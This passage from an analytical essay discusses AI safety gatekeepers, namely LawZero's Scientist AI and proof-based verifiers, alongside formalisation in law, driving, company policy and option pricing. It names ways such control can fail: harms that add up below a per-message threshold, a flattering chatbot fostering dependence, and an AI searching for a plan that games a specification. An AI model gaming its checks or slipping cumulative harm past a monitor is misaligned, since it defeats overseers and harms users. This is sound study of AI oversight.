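1. Before training, software rewrites the data to separate facts from claims. If someone posted online that this type of gauge never sticks, the record says only that a person wrote this.
2. A neural network proposes theories to explain the evidence, in ordinary language, mathematics or code. One theory is that the gauge works and nobody has used the tank. Another is that the gauge has stuck.
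3. The system weights the theories as in the hospital example, by how plausible they were beforehand and how well they explain the evidence, and it treats simpler theories as more plausible. If each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, and the stuck gauge takes six more bits, that theory starts out 1/64 as plausible as the other. If a frozen reading is 16 times as likely when the gauge has stuck, the odds become 16 to 64, which is a probability of 20%.
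4. The system averages the theories' predictions. If the chance of an overflow is 0.1% with a working gauge and 30% with a stuck one, the average is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 6.1%.
5. The gatekeeper compares this with a threshold. If the limit is 1%, the valve stays shut.

Nobody could list every theory about a waterworks, so another neural network learns to approximate the average directly. Engineers don't have to write or audit a formal model. Instead, people describe the harm in a sentence, such as "the tank overflows", and the system allows for several possible meanings.

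As with the hospital's staff rota, an average can hide a danger that one theory predicts. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and Cohen (2024) consider using the most pessimistic theory instead, which here gives 30%. The true risk cannot be higher than this if the true theory is among those the system considers. But somebody has to decide which theories are too implausible to count, because without a cut-off, some theory will predict disaster whatever the AI does, and the gatekeeper will block everything.

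Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a more exact rule in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The gatekeeper withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by α or more compared with doing nothing, where a harm with probability p has odds p/(1 − p). With α = 0.7, it blocks any answer that would at least roughly double the odds of harm. The rule assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, and the paper says that other cases need separate analysis. For example, if the tank supplies a hospital, keeping the valve shut might be worse than an overflow.

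### What the convergence claims assume

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that more computing power will reliably make Scientist AI more accurate, and that in the limit its answers will converge on the correct probabilities, meaning those justified by the evidence. If the data contain nothing about gauges that freeze in winter, no amount of computing power will make up for that.

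To get from there to the truth, Bengio and colleagues need several further assumptions:

- At least one theory that the system can express describes the world correctly.
- With enough data, the system learns as much about which theory is correct as observation could ever reveal.
- Causal laws do not change, so the mechanism behind any future event has also been at work in the past.
- Training brings the network's answers close to the probabilities that the evidence supports.

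These assumptions are plausible for a waterworks. The one about causal laws looks doubtful for an economy, though a theory can include how people respond to a new policy, which is what Lucas asked of economists. Finding data that would identify the right theory is harder, because nobody has yet observed a society in which AI approves most loans. The claims also describe only what happens as training continues indefinitely. They don't bound the error after a given amount of training, which a guarantee about tomorrow's loans would require.

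A separate theorem bounds the probability that training accidentally produces a system whose errors combine to let serious harm through. The bound is C × R, where R is the largest share of such systems among untrained ones with similar scores on the training objective, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. According to the paper, both numbers should be small, partly because training never rewards the system for what happens after it answers, but nobody can calculate either number in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

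### What LawZero had built by late 2026

By late November 2026, LawZero had published much more theory than evidence. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the software that separates facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that researchers had tried the proposed methods for weighing theories only on short theories in particular fields. LawZero's research page described one experiment, in which researchers disturbed language models' internal activity for one sentence and the models could often identify that sentence. The page listed no test of a gatekeeper.

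The project has plenty of support. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale. According to a LawZero press release, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million in September. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

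Those products may differ from the system in the theorems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes to start by fine-tuning an existing AI model, and The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reports that the immediate goal is a tool that can be attached to other companies' models. But the formal argument is about a predictor that developers train from scratch, so that it does not pick up human goals by imitating human writing. A fine-tuned gatekeeper might work well, but developers would have to show that by testing. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero calls the argument a case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to check those assumptions.

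### A valve, a loan and a persuasive message

The two kinds of gatekeeper can answer different questions about the same request.

| Request | Proof-based gatekeeper | Scientist AI, if it works as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Open a valve | Proves that the tank cannot overflow if the gauge and the flow limit are right | Estimates the chance of an overflow, including the chance that the gauge is wrong |
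| Approve a loan | Proves that the loan meets the bank's written rules | Estimates the chance that the loan will harm the borrower, with no known limit on the error |
| Send a persuasive message | Proves that the message is on an approved list or below a length limit | Estimates the chance that the message will harm the reader, with no known limit on the error and few recorded outcomes to learn from |

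For the valve, the proof gives much stronger assurance if its assumptions hold, but only the estimate accounts for the suspicious gauge. Engineers could use both, opening the valve only if the proof succeeds and the estimated chance of a false assumption is low enough.

A bank might require that repayments take no more than 30% of a borrower's recorded income. If she earns £2,000 a month and would repay £500, the proof that she meets the rule takes one line, but it doesn't cover the possibility that she is about to lose her job. Scientist AI could take account of news about her employer, but it would also have to deal with the vagueness of "harm". Suppose it estimates a 4% chance that she will default, a 9% chance that she will fall behind on her rent, and a 30% chance that she will regret the loan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recommends blocking an action if the risk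 is too high under any plausible interpretation of the safety specification. With a 10% limit, the bank would refuse her because she might regret the loan, although she would very probably repay it. To write a formal specification, the bank would have had to decide beforehand whether regret counts as harm.

An estimate adds most in the case of the persuasive message, because a proof about the length of a message gives almost no information about its effect. But small effects can accumulate. Suppose each of a chatbot's messages raises the log-odds that a user comes to serious harm by 0.05, and the gatekeeper blocks only increases of 0.1 or more. Every message passes, but if the increases add up over 100 messages, they multiply the odds by about 148, which turns a risk of 0.1% into one of about 13%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and say developers must check the combined effect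 separately.

They also use a mental-health chatbot to illustrate why a dangerous gatekeeper should be rare. To let the chatbot harm 100 users over 100 critical messages each, the gatekeeper would have to make 10,000 wrong judgements. If 1% of possible predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence, which would be a very bad assumption for honest mistakes. A system that has not learned that constant flattery can make lonely people dependent will make the same mistake in every conversation. If the data don't show this effect, the theorem doesn't count the system as dangerous, because it measures danger by the probabilities that the data support.

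### Consistent models can be wrong

Checking some scientific models for consistency instead of correctness, as ARIA suggests verifiers might do, would also weaken the assurance. Ammann suggests this for fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, which have many kinds of evidence and uncertain causes, but she does not define the two terms. In the usual sense, a model is correct if it describes the world accurately, and consistent if its statements don't contradict each other or, on a stricter reading, the data. A verifier can check for contradictions even if no one knows how an economy works.

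Suppose a country's income is the sum of household and government spending. Last year households spent £80 billion and the government spent £20 billion, so income was £100 billion. One economist believes households spend 80% of national income. Another believes households spend £30 billion plus 50% of national income. Both models give the correct £80 billion for last year's household spending, and both are internally consistent.

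Now an AI proposes to cut government spending to £15 billion, and the specification requires income of at least £85 billion. In the first model, income falls to 15/0.2, or £75 billion. In the second, it falls to (30 + 15)/0.5, or £90 billion. A gatekeeper that uses the second model will approve the cut. If the first model is correct, income falls by a quarter, and a consistency check would not have revealed the problem beforehand.

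Checking for consistency is still useful. If one team assumes that households spend 80% of their income and another assumes that they save 30%, a verifier can find the conflict before anyone relies on the combined model. Scientist AI would go further and keep both economists' models. If it gave them equal weight, it would put the chance of breaking the limit at 50% and block the cut. This works only if the theories it considers include the correct model or another that predicts the same breach.

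### A weaker limit and a different pressure

A prison service could use Scientist AI as a parole gatekeeper without having even a poor formal model. It could ask whether releasing someone is too risky and get a numerical estimate of the risk. That estimate might be fairly good, given how well AI now forecasts public events. If the lack of formal models keeps gatekeepers out of social life, it should keep out only the proof-based kind.

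Weaker guarantees also give people less reason to fear that society will be simplified to fit the models. A probabilistic gatekeeper could read the untidy notes of the home-care agency's carers, estimate how long each client will need, and approve a plan that leaves room for long conversations. The agency would not need to end every visit after 30 minutes to make a proof work. Pressure to standardise would remain where a regulator or insurer insists on proof. Elsewhere, the agency would have a new reason to record what carers and clients say to each other, since this would probably improve the estimates, and clients might lose some privacy as a result.

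### When nobody can audit the judgement

People can use an AI they don't trust if it provides proofs, because a small, simple checker can verify them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that a Scientist AI gatekeeper must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. People would then have to rely on one very powerful system to protect them from another, and the case for trusting the gatekeeper would depend on how developers trained it.

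Decisions would also be harder to challenge. If a bank refuses a loan because repayments would take 31% of the applicant's income, she can show that the income figure is out of date or argue that the 30% rule is unfair. She could do much less to contest a refusal based on an estimated 12% risk of harm. Scientist AI could help by reporting the statements behind its estimate, such as that her employer will probably close, and she might be able to show that one of them is false. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network may contain knowledge it cannot express in words, so the statements might not be the whole reason for the refusal.

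Some mistakes would also be hard to discover from experience. If the bank refuses everyone whose estimated risk is above 10%, it never finds out whether their real risk was 3%. It could approve a few of these loans at random to check, but that test would be too risky for a gatekeeper that screens for dangerous viruses.

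## Does formalising an activity change the activity?

Scott's foresters changed their trees until a model fitted them. If people who want a guarantee tend to do this, similar changes should appear in other activities that people have formalised for machines, such as driving, benefit law, company policies and the pricing of financial contracts. Some of these activities did change to fit the model, but in others the people writing the model mostly adapted it to the activity.

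### Building the world around the machine

A dishwasher can't wash up at a sink, so its makers built a waterproof box around what it can do. In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, the philosopher Floridi (2019) calls adapting an environment to a machine's abilities *enveloping*. The term comes from industrial robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space in which it can work successfully. Floridi's larger example is Amazon's warehouses, because the company designs the whole building to suit the robots that move its shelves. He also expects a driverless shuttle at an airport to be more practical than a driverless school bus in his village, where snow, country lanes and gaps in satellite coverage are hard to control.

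*AI and the path to envelopment* recommends enveloping as a safety measure, arguing that society should confine AI to small, controlled environments instead of insisting that people can follow its reasoning. This is easy to accept for a dishwasher, which only takes up kitchen space, but harder for a warehouse, where people also work. Schneier and Raghavan write that Amazon made its warehouse workers perform precisely defined tasks in coordination with robots, and that Uber and Lyft made drivers follow an algorithm's directions, much like robots. The companies presumably gain speed, while the workers lose some freedom to decide how to do their jobs. But the essay doesn't compare workers' routines before and after the robots arrived, so it is weak evidence of how much changed.

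Developers of driverless cars begin by describing the environment. A car's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which it can drive without help, such as certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. ISO's international standard *Road Vehicles* (2023) supplies categories for describing these conditions in a form that people and machines can read. In notes on the UK government's *Automated Vehicles Bill*, officials quote a test of whether someone has to watch the road. One requirement is that the car can detect when it has left its domain, much as a gatekeeper's runtime monitor detects when the world no longer matches the model.

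A written domain specifies where the car may drive, without changing any road. To cover more places, the company can improve the car, or somebody can adapt the roads. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, expected automation to arrive first in the environments "most able to support" it, which would give towns that want driverless cars a reason to adapt.

So far, much of the improvement has been in the cars. Waymo has sold driverless rides on ordinary streets in Phoenix since 2020. It mapped the streets in detail first, but nobody had to rebuild them. This fits Floridi's remark that a machine needs less enveloping the more sophisticated it is, but fits less well with his prediction that driverless cars will become a commodity the day people manage to envelop the cars' surroundings.

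### Road rules that cars can read

In Britain, the clearest adaptation is to *traffic regulation orders*, the legal documents councils use to set speed limits, parking restrictions and temporary closures. The Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* cites a 2018 report which found that the orders had no standard, machine-readable format, so companies had to collect the information by hand.

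The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires councils to publish their traffic regulation orders as data in a common format. The government wanted developers to be able to build a digital map of speed limits, bus lanes, closures and parking bays to help self-driving cars operate safely. By late September 2026 the detailed regulations had not gone before Parliament, according to AppyWay's *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*, a guide from a company that sells councils the software. Once the regulations pass, councils will have about 12 weeks to start using the format. The government is giving each highway authority in England £37,000 towards the cost, or about £5.9 million in total.

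Practice is changing to suit machines, but self-driving cars are only part of the reason. In the parliamentary debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 93*, the Labour MP Grahame Morris said it was vital that automated vehicles can follow traffic rules, and added that the measure would have much wider benefits, for instance for sat navs. The industry may also exaggerate how much the cars need machine-readable traffic orders. In July 2025, UKTN (2025) reported that a group of transport technology firms had written to the government to demand a firm deadline. According to TransportXtra's *Open letter calls for certainty on D-TROs*, the signatories argued that autonomous vehicles could not interpret and obey the rules of the road without machine-readable orders, but Waymo's experience in Phoenix suggests that they can. AppyWay, whose chief executive led the letter, stands to gain from a deadline.

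Car developers, map makers and drivers looking for somewhere to park are also likely to benefit. Councils may too. AppyWay says Cambridgeshire halved the time it spends producing orders, although this is a sales claim. The losses are harder to see. The designers of a format have to decide in advance what an order can express. If an official wants to close a street "during term time", someone may have to enter the dates and correct them when a school changes its calendar. AppyWay also advertises that councils will rely less on a single specialist. That helps when the specialist retires, but the council may no longer know why a restriction was there if only she knew the reason.

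The reform may affect what the rules require as well as how councils publish them. AppyWay says the reform includes a review of the list of bodies councils must consult about traffic orders, to add the self-driving industry. Companies that asked for readable rules would then also be consulted on what those rules require.

### Law as a computer program

Tax and benefit laws are much longer than traffic orders, and governments already rely on computers to apply them. The French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages. The tax authority calculates what each person owes using a program written in M, a custom language from 1990. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes how researchers worked out exactly what programs in M mean, designed a cleaner language called M++, and wrote a compiler that handles both. They are using the compiler to look for mistakes and ultimately hope to prove that the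 program implements the law correctly.

*Catala* (2021) presents a programming language made for legislation. Laws often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another, sometimes many pages later. In most programming languages, a programmer would have to merge them into one long chain of conditions. In Catala, the programmer writes the code for each article next to its legal text and marks which articles are exceptions to which. When an exception's conditions hold, it overrides the general rule, and if two exceptions conflict, the program reports an error. The designers adapted the formal model to the way legislators already write.

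Catala's designers tested the language on French family benefits, which depend on the number of dependent children in a household. Their program, including the legal text, was about 1,500 lines long. They compared it with OpenFisca, an existing program that calculates the same benefits in 365 lines, and found a discrepancy, which they present as an example of how formalising a law exposes bugs in existing software. Families gain from such corrections because they can find out more reliably what they are entitled to, and it is hard to think of anyone who loses. But this is only one discrepancy in one benefit, and the designers were testing their own language.

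An ambiguity in a law is harder to fix than a bug, because there may be no right answer. Suppose a law pays £100 a month for each child who lives with the claimant, and a girl spends alternate weeks with each of her separated parents. The law could entitle each parent to £100, each parent to £50, or only one of them to £100. A caseworker could ask who buys her clothes and decide case by case, but a program needs a general rule. If the programmer chooses equal shares, a parent who pays for nearly everything gets only £50 under a rule that no legislator voted for.

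*Rules as code* is meant to settle such questions earlier. In a 2020 paper for the OECD, James Mohun and Alex Roberts described how governments could produce an official machine-readable version of a rule while still drafting the text. Lawyers and programmers would then notice the problem of separated parents in time for the legislature to decide it. But this also gives drafters a reason to prefer rules that are easy to program, such as "costs up to £200" instead of "reasonable costs". A family with an unusual but reasonable expense of £300 would then be worse off. The OECD paper explains the approach and argues for it, so it provides little evidence of how often drafters would do this.

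Floridi's comparison of chess with football helps explain why some formalisation goes smoothly. The rules of chess create the game and settle every legal move in advance, so the AI system AlphaZero could learn it by playing 44 million games against itself, without any human examples. The rules of football regulate kicking a ball, which people could already do, and leave open how the players will move. A family benefit is like chess, because it exists only as the law defines it. Bringing up a child is more like football. Calculating the benefit becomes difficult when it depends on how the child is being brought up, for example when a program has to decide which parent the child lives with.

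### Checking a chatbot against company policy

A company can formalise its own policies with much less procedure than a legislature. In December 2024, Amazon introduced Automated Reasoning checks, a service that compares an AI's answers with a company's written rules, and made it generally available in August 2025. The customer first uploads a document, such as its parental leave policy. Software translates the document into variables and logical rules, which employees can review and correct. When somebody asks the AI a question, a language model translates the question and the answer into the same variables. A logic engine then checks whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or does neither.

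Suppose the policy says that full-time employees with at least 12 months' service may take parental leave. A literal translation is

(full-time and months of service ≥ 12) → eligible.

The chatbot tells a part-time employee that she is not eligible for leave. Most readers of the policy would probably agree, but the answer doesn't follow from the rule, which doesn't mention part-time staff. For the checker to confirm the answer, the company has to change "if" to "only if" in the rule. Before the change, a sympathetic manager could have granted her the leave without breaking a written rule, but afterwards could not.

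The company would also have to decide whether 30 hours a week is full-time. Employees gain from clear definitions, since they can plan around them and don't depend on a kind manager. People just outside the definition lose, because someone might have made an exception for them. The company can avoid this by leaving the gap in its rules and having the chatbot refer such questions to a person.

Amazon's documentation explains how the product works, but nobody appears to have published an independent study of what companies do to their policies after adopting it, so the change from "if" to "only if" is plausible but undocumented. A successful check also doesn't show that an answer is true of the person who asked. If an employee writes that she has worked there for 14 months "with a break", and the language model records 14 months of service, the logic engine will apply the rules correctly to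 an inaccurate record.

### A formula that changed its market

The history of option pricing provides much better evidence, because researchers have followed it for decades. As MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, explains, a call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price on or before a given date. In 1973, the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option on a share should cost. If the share pays no dividends and the holder can use the option only on the final day, the price is

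C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

S is the current share price, K is the set price, r is the interest rate on a riskless loan, and T is the time left in years. The volatility σ measures how much the share price varies over a year, and N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d. If S and K are both $100, r is 5%, σ is 20% and the option lasts a year, it should cost $10.45. N(d₁) is then about 0.64, so a dealer who has sold the option can offset the risk by holding 0.64 of a share and adjusting this amount as the price moves.

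At first, the Black-Scholes formula did not describe real option prices very accurately. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and Its Worlds*, recounts that Black and Scholes tested it on a New York broker's records and found only an approximate fit. When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, prices there differed even more from the formula's. By the second half of the 1970s, the differences had become too small to matter economically.

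Traders helped bring this about by using the formula. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices, which they could use to find overpriced or underpriced options. If the option in the example was trading at $12, its implied volatility was about 24%. A trader who saw another option on the same share with an implied volatility of 20% could sell the first and buy the second. Enough trades like this would push the two figures together. This helped the formula pass an important test, which was whether all options on a share with the same end date implied the same volatility.

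The rules and customs of the market also moved towards what Black and Scholes had assumed.

| Assumption | The market in 1973 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Trading costs nothing | Commissions were high everywhere | Costs came close to zero for major investment banks |
| Anyone can borrow the full price of a share at the riskless rate | The Federal Reserve banned buying shares entirely on credit | Options dealers could borrow the full amount if their shareholdings stayed close to the formula's ratio |
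| Selling borrowed shares carries no penalty | Lenders kept the proceeds as collateral, and some or all of the interest | Conditions became considerably closer to the assumption |

MacKenzie calls the change in borrowing rules a "delightfully direct loop", because the formula helped to make one of its own assumptions true. The formula also made options respectable. A lawyer for the Chicago exchange recalled that people used to bring up gambling, but that he never heard the word again after the formula caught on. Free-market economists, who were campaigning for lighter regulation at the time, also contributed, as did better technology, which made trading cheaper.

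MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, conclude that the theory succeeded because traders used it and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because it discovered price patterns that already existed. The change went further than in the earlier example of the bank, whose predictions of default raised the default rate, because here people also rewrote the rules.

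The formula assumes that large, sudden changes in share prices are practically impossible, and nobody had the power to make that assumption true. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%, and futures on another index, the S&P 500, fell by 29%. If the assumption had been right, the probability of the fall in futures would have been about 10⁻¹⁶⁰, too small to expect such a fall even once in the roughly 5 × 10¹² days since the Big Bang.

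The formula may have contributed to the crash. Many large investors were using "portfolio insurance", a strategy derived from option theory that required them to sell as prices fell. A presidential commission blamed this selling for worsening the fall, though economists disagree about how much it did.

After the crash, prices moved away from the formula again. Options that protect against a steep fall became more expensive than the formula predicts. MacKenzie notes that the difference is too large to be only a correction for the chance of big price movements. He suggests that the difference is partly the market's collective defence against another crash, which could bankrupt the dealers and threaten the exchanges.

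Personal trust helped the markets survive that week. After a normal day, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which traded the futures, moved about $120 million from traders who had lost money to those who had made it. On the night of the crash it had to move about twenty times as much, and by morning $400 million was still missing. Leo Melamed, who led the exchange, telephoned its bank, and the bank's chairman agreed to cover the shortfall three minutes before trading was due to start. The formula did not include such relationships, but without them the exchange might not have reopened.

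Researchers disagree about how much the formula changed the market. *On Performativity* (2017) argues that the formula never became self-fulfilling, and that the crash proves the financial world never fitted the theory. Mixon (2009) found that nineteenth-century traders priced options much as traders do today, including the higher implied volatility for some options that MacKenzie describes after 1987. Prices are much closer to the models now, but the biggest change, a sharp fall in implied volatility relative to actual volatility, came as soon as the Chicago exchange opened. Traders had had little time to learn the formula by then, so the exchange itself probably accounts for some of the change.

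Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, warns that it is too easy to show that a theory affects a market, because markets consist of what people do. A much bolder claim is that any formula would have come true if people with enough authority had proposed it. MacKenzie calls this claim crude, and the 1987 crash is good evidence against it. The option-pricing formula changed prices, borrowing rules and the reputation of options, but could not prevent crashes. The exchange and its dealers gained a large new business, and buyers could get options more cheaply. Some of the harm fell on people who had never traded an option, because the crash nearly brought down much of the American financial system.

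### When people aim at the measure

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. People now usually state *Goodhart's law* as "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target." In enveloping, a warehouse designer changes the building so that the robots' model of it is accurate, whereas under Goodhart's law, people change what they do to score well on the measure, which then describes the activity less accurately.

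Schneier and Raghavan mention some small examples. Amazon delivery drivers have hung smartphones in trees to trick the company's system, apparently into registering them as closer to the next order. Podcasters deliberately mispronounce words, because listeners write in to correct them and the algorithms count the corrections as engagement.

A benefits office could do something similar with a formal specification. Suppose it must decide 95% of claims within 20 days. Of 1,000 claims in a month, 900 are simple enough to meet the deadline and 100 are not, so the office achieves 90%. It then returns 60 of the difficult claims as "incomplete", which removes them from the count and forces 60 families to start again. Now 900 of the remaining 940 claims meet the deadline, or 95.7%, so the office has met its target.

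A gatekeeper that checked plans against this specification would approve the plan to return the claims, because that plan satisfies it. The danger would probably be greater with an AI than with office staff, who may be ashamed to treat families this way. An AI that searches thousands of plans for the cheapest one that passes could find this trick even if nobody had thought of it.

The obvious remedy is to define "incomplete" more strictly, for example by requiring the office to list the documents each type of claim needs and record why it returned each claim. This would stop the trick, but claimants would have more forms to fill in and staff would have less discretion. Goodhart's law can therefore create pressure to formalise an activity further, even if nobody set out to simplify it.

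### When the pressure is strong

Whether people changed the activity or the model depended largely on what they had the power to change. Catala's designers could not amend French law, so they built a better programming language. Regulators could relax borrowing rules for options dealers, and Parliament can tell councils how to publish traffic orders. A company can quickly rewrite its leave policy. Laws can't prevent stock market crashes or snow on country roads, so in those cases people have to improve the model or accept that it will sometimes fail.

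The pressure also grows when an authority attaches a benefit or a penalty to the formal version. Dealers had an extra reason to follow the formula once it entitled them to borrow more. Councils are adopting the new format partly because the law requires it and the government is helping to pay. By contrast, an employer that chooses to try Amazon's checker can drop it if it causes too much trouble.

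Reshaping did less visible harm where the people affected could object. French families have no reason to resist a correct calculation of their benefits, and councils have had years to comment on the plans for traffic orders. Warehouse workers and the part-time employee have much less influence over the definitions that affect them, and researchers have documented their losses least.

None of these examples involves a gatekeeper over advanced AI. Waymo could sell rides on the basis of tests, maps and a growing record of journeys, without first proving that its cars would be safe on every street. As its cars improved, they could handle more streets without alterations. With a gatekeeper, a more capable AI driver would not by itself reduce the pressure to alter streets, because the verifier would still need a bound on what pedestrians might do. If a regulator demanded such a bound, fences along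 the pavement would be a cheap way to supply it.
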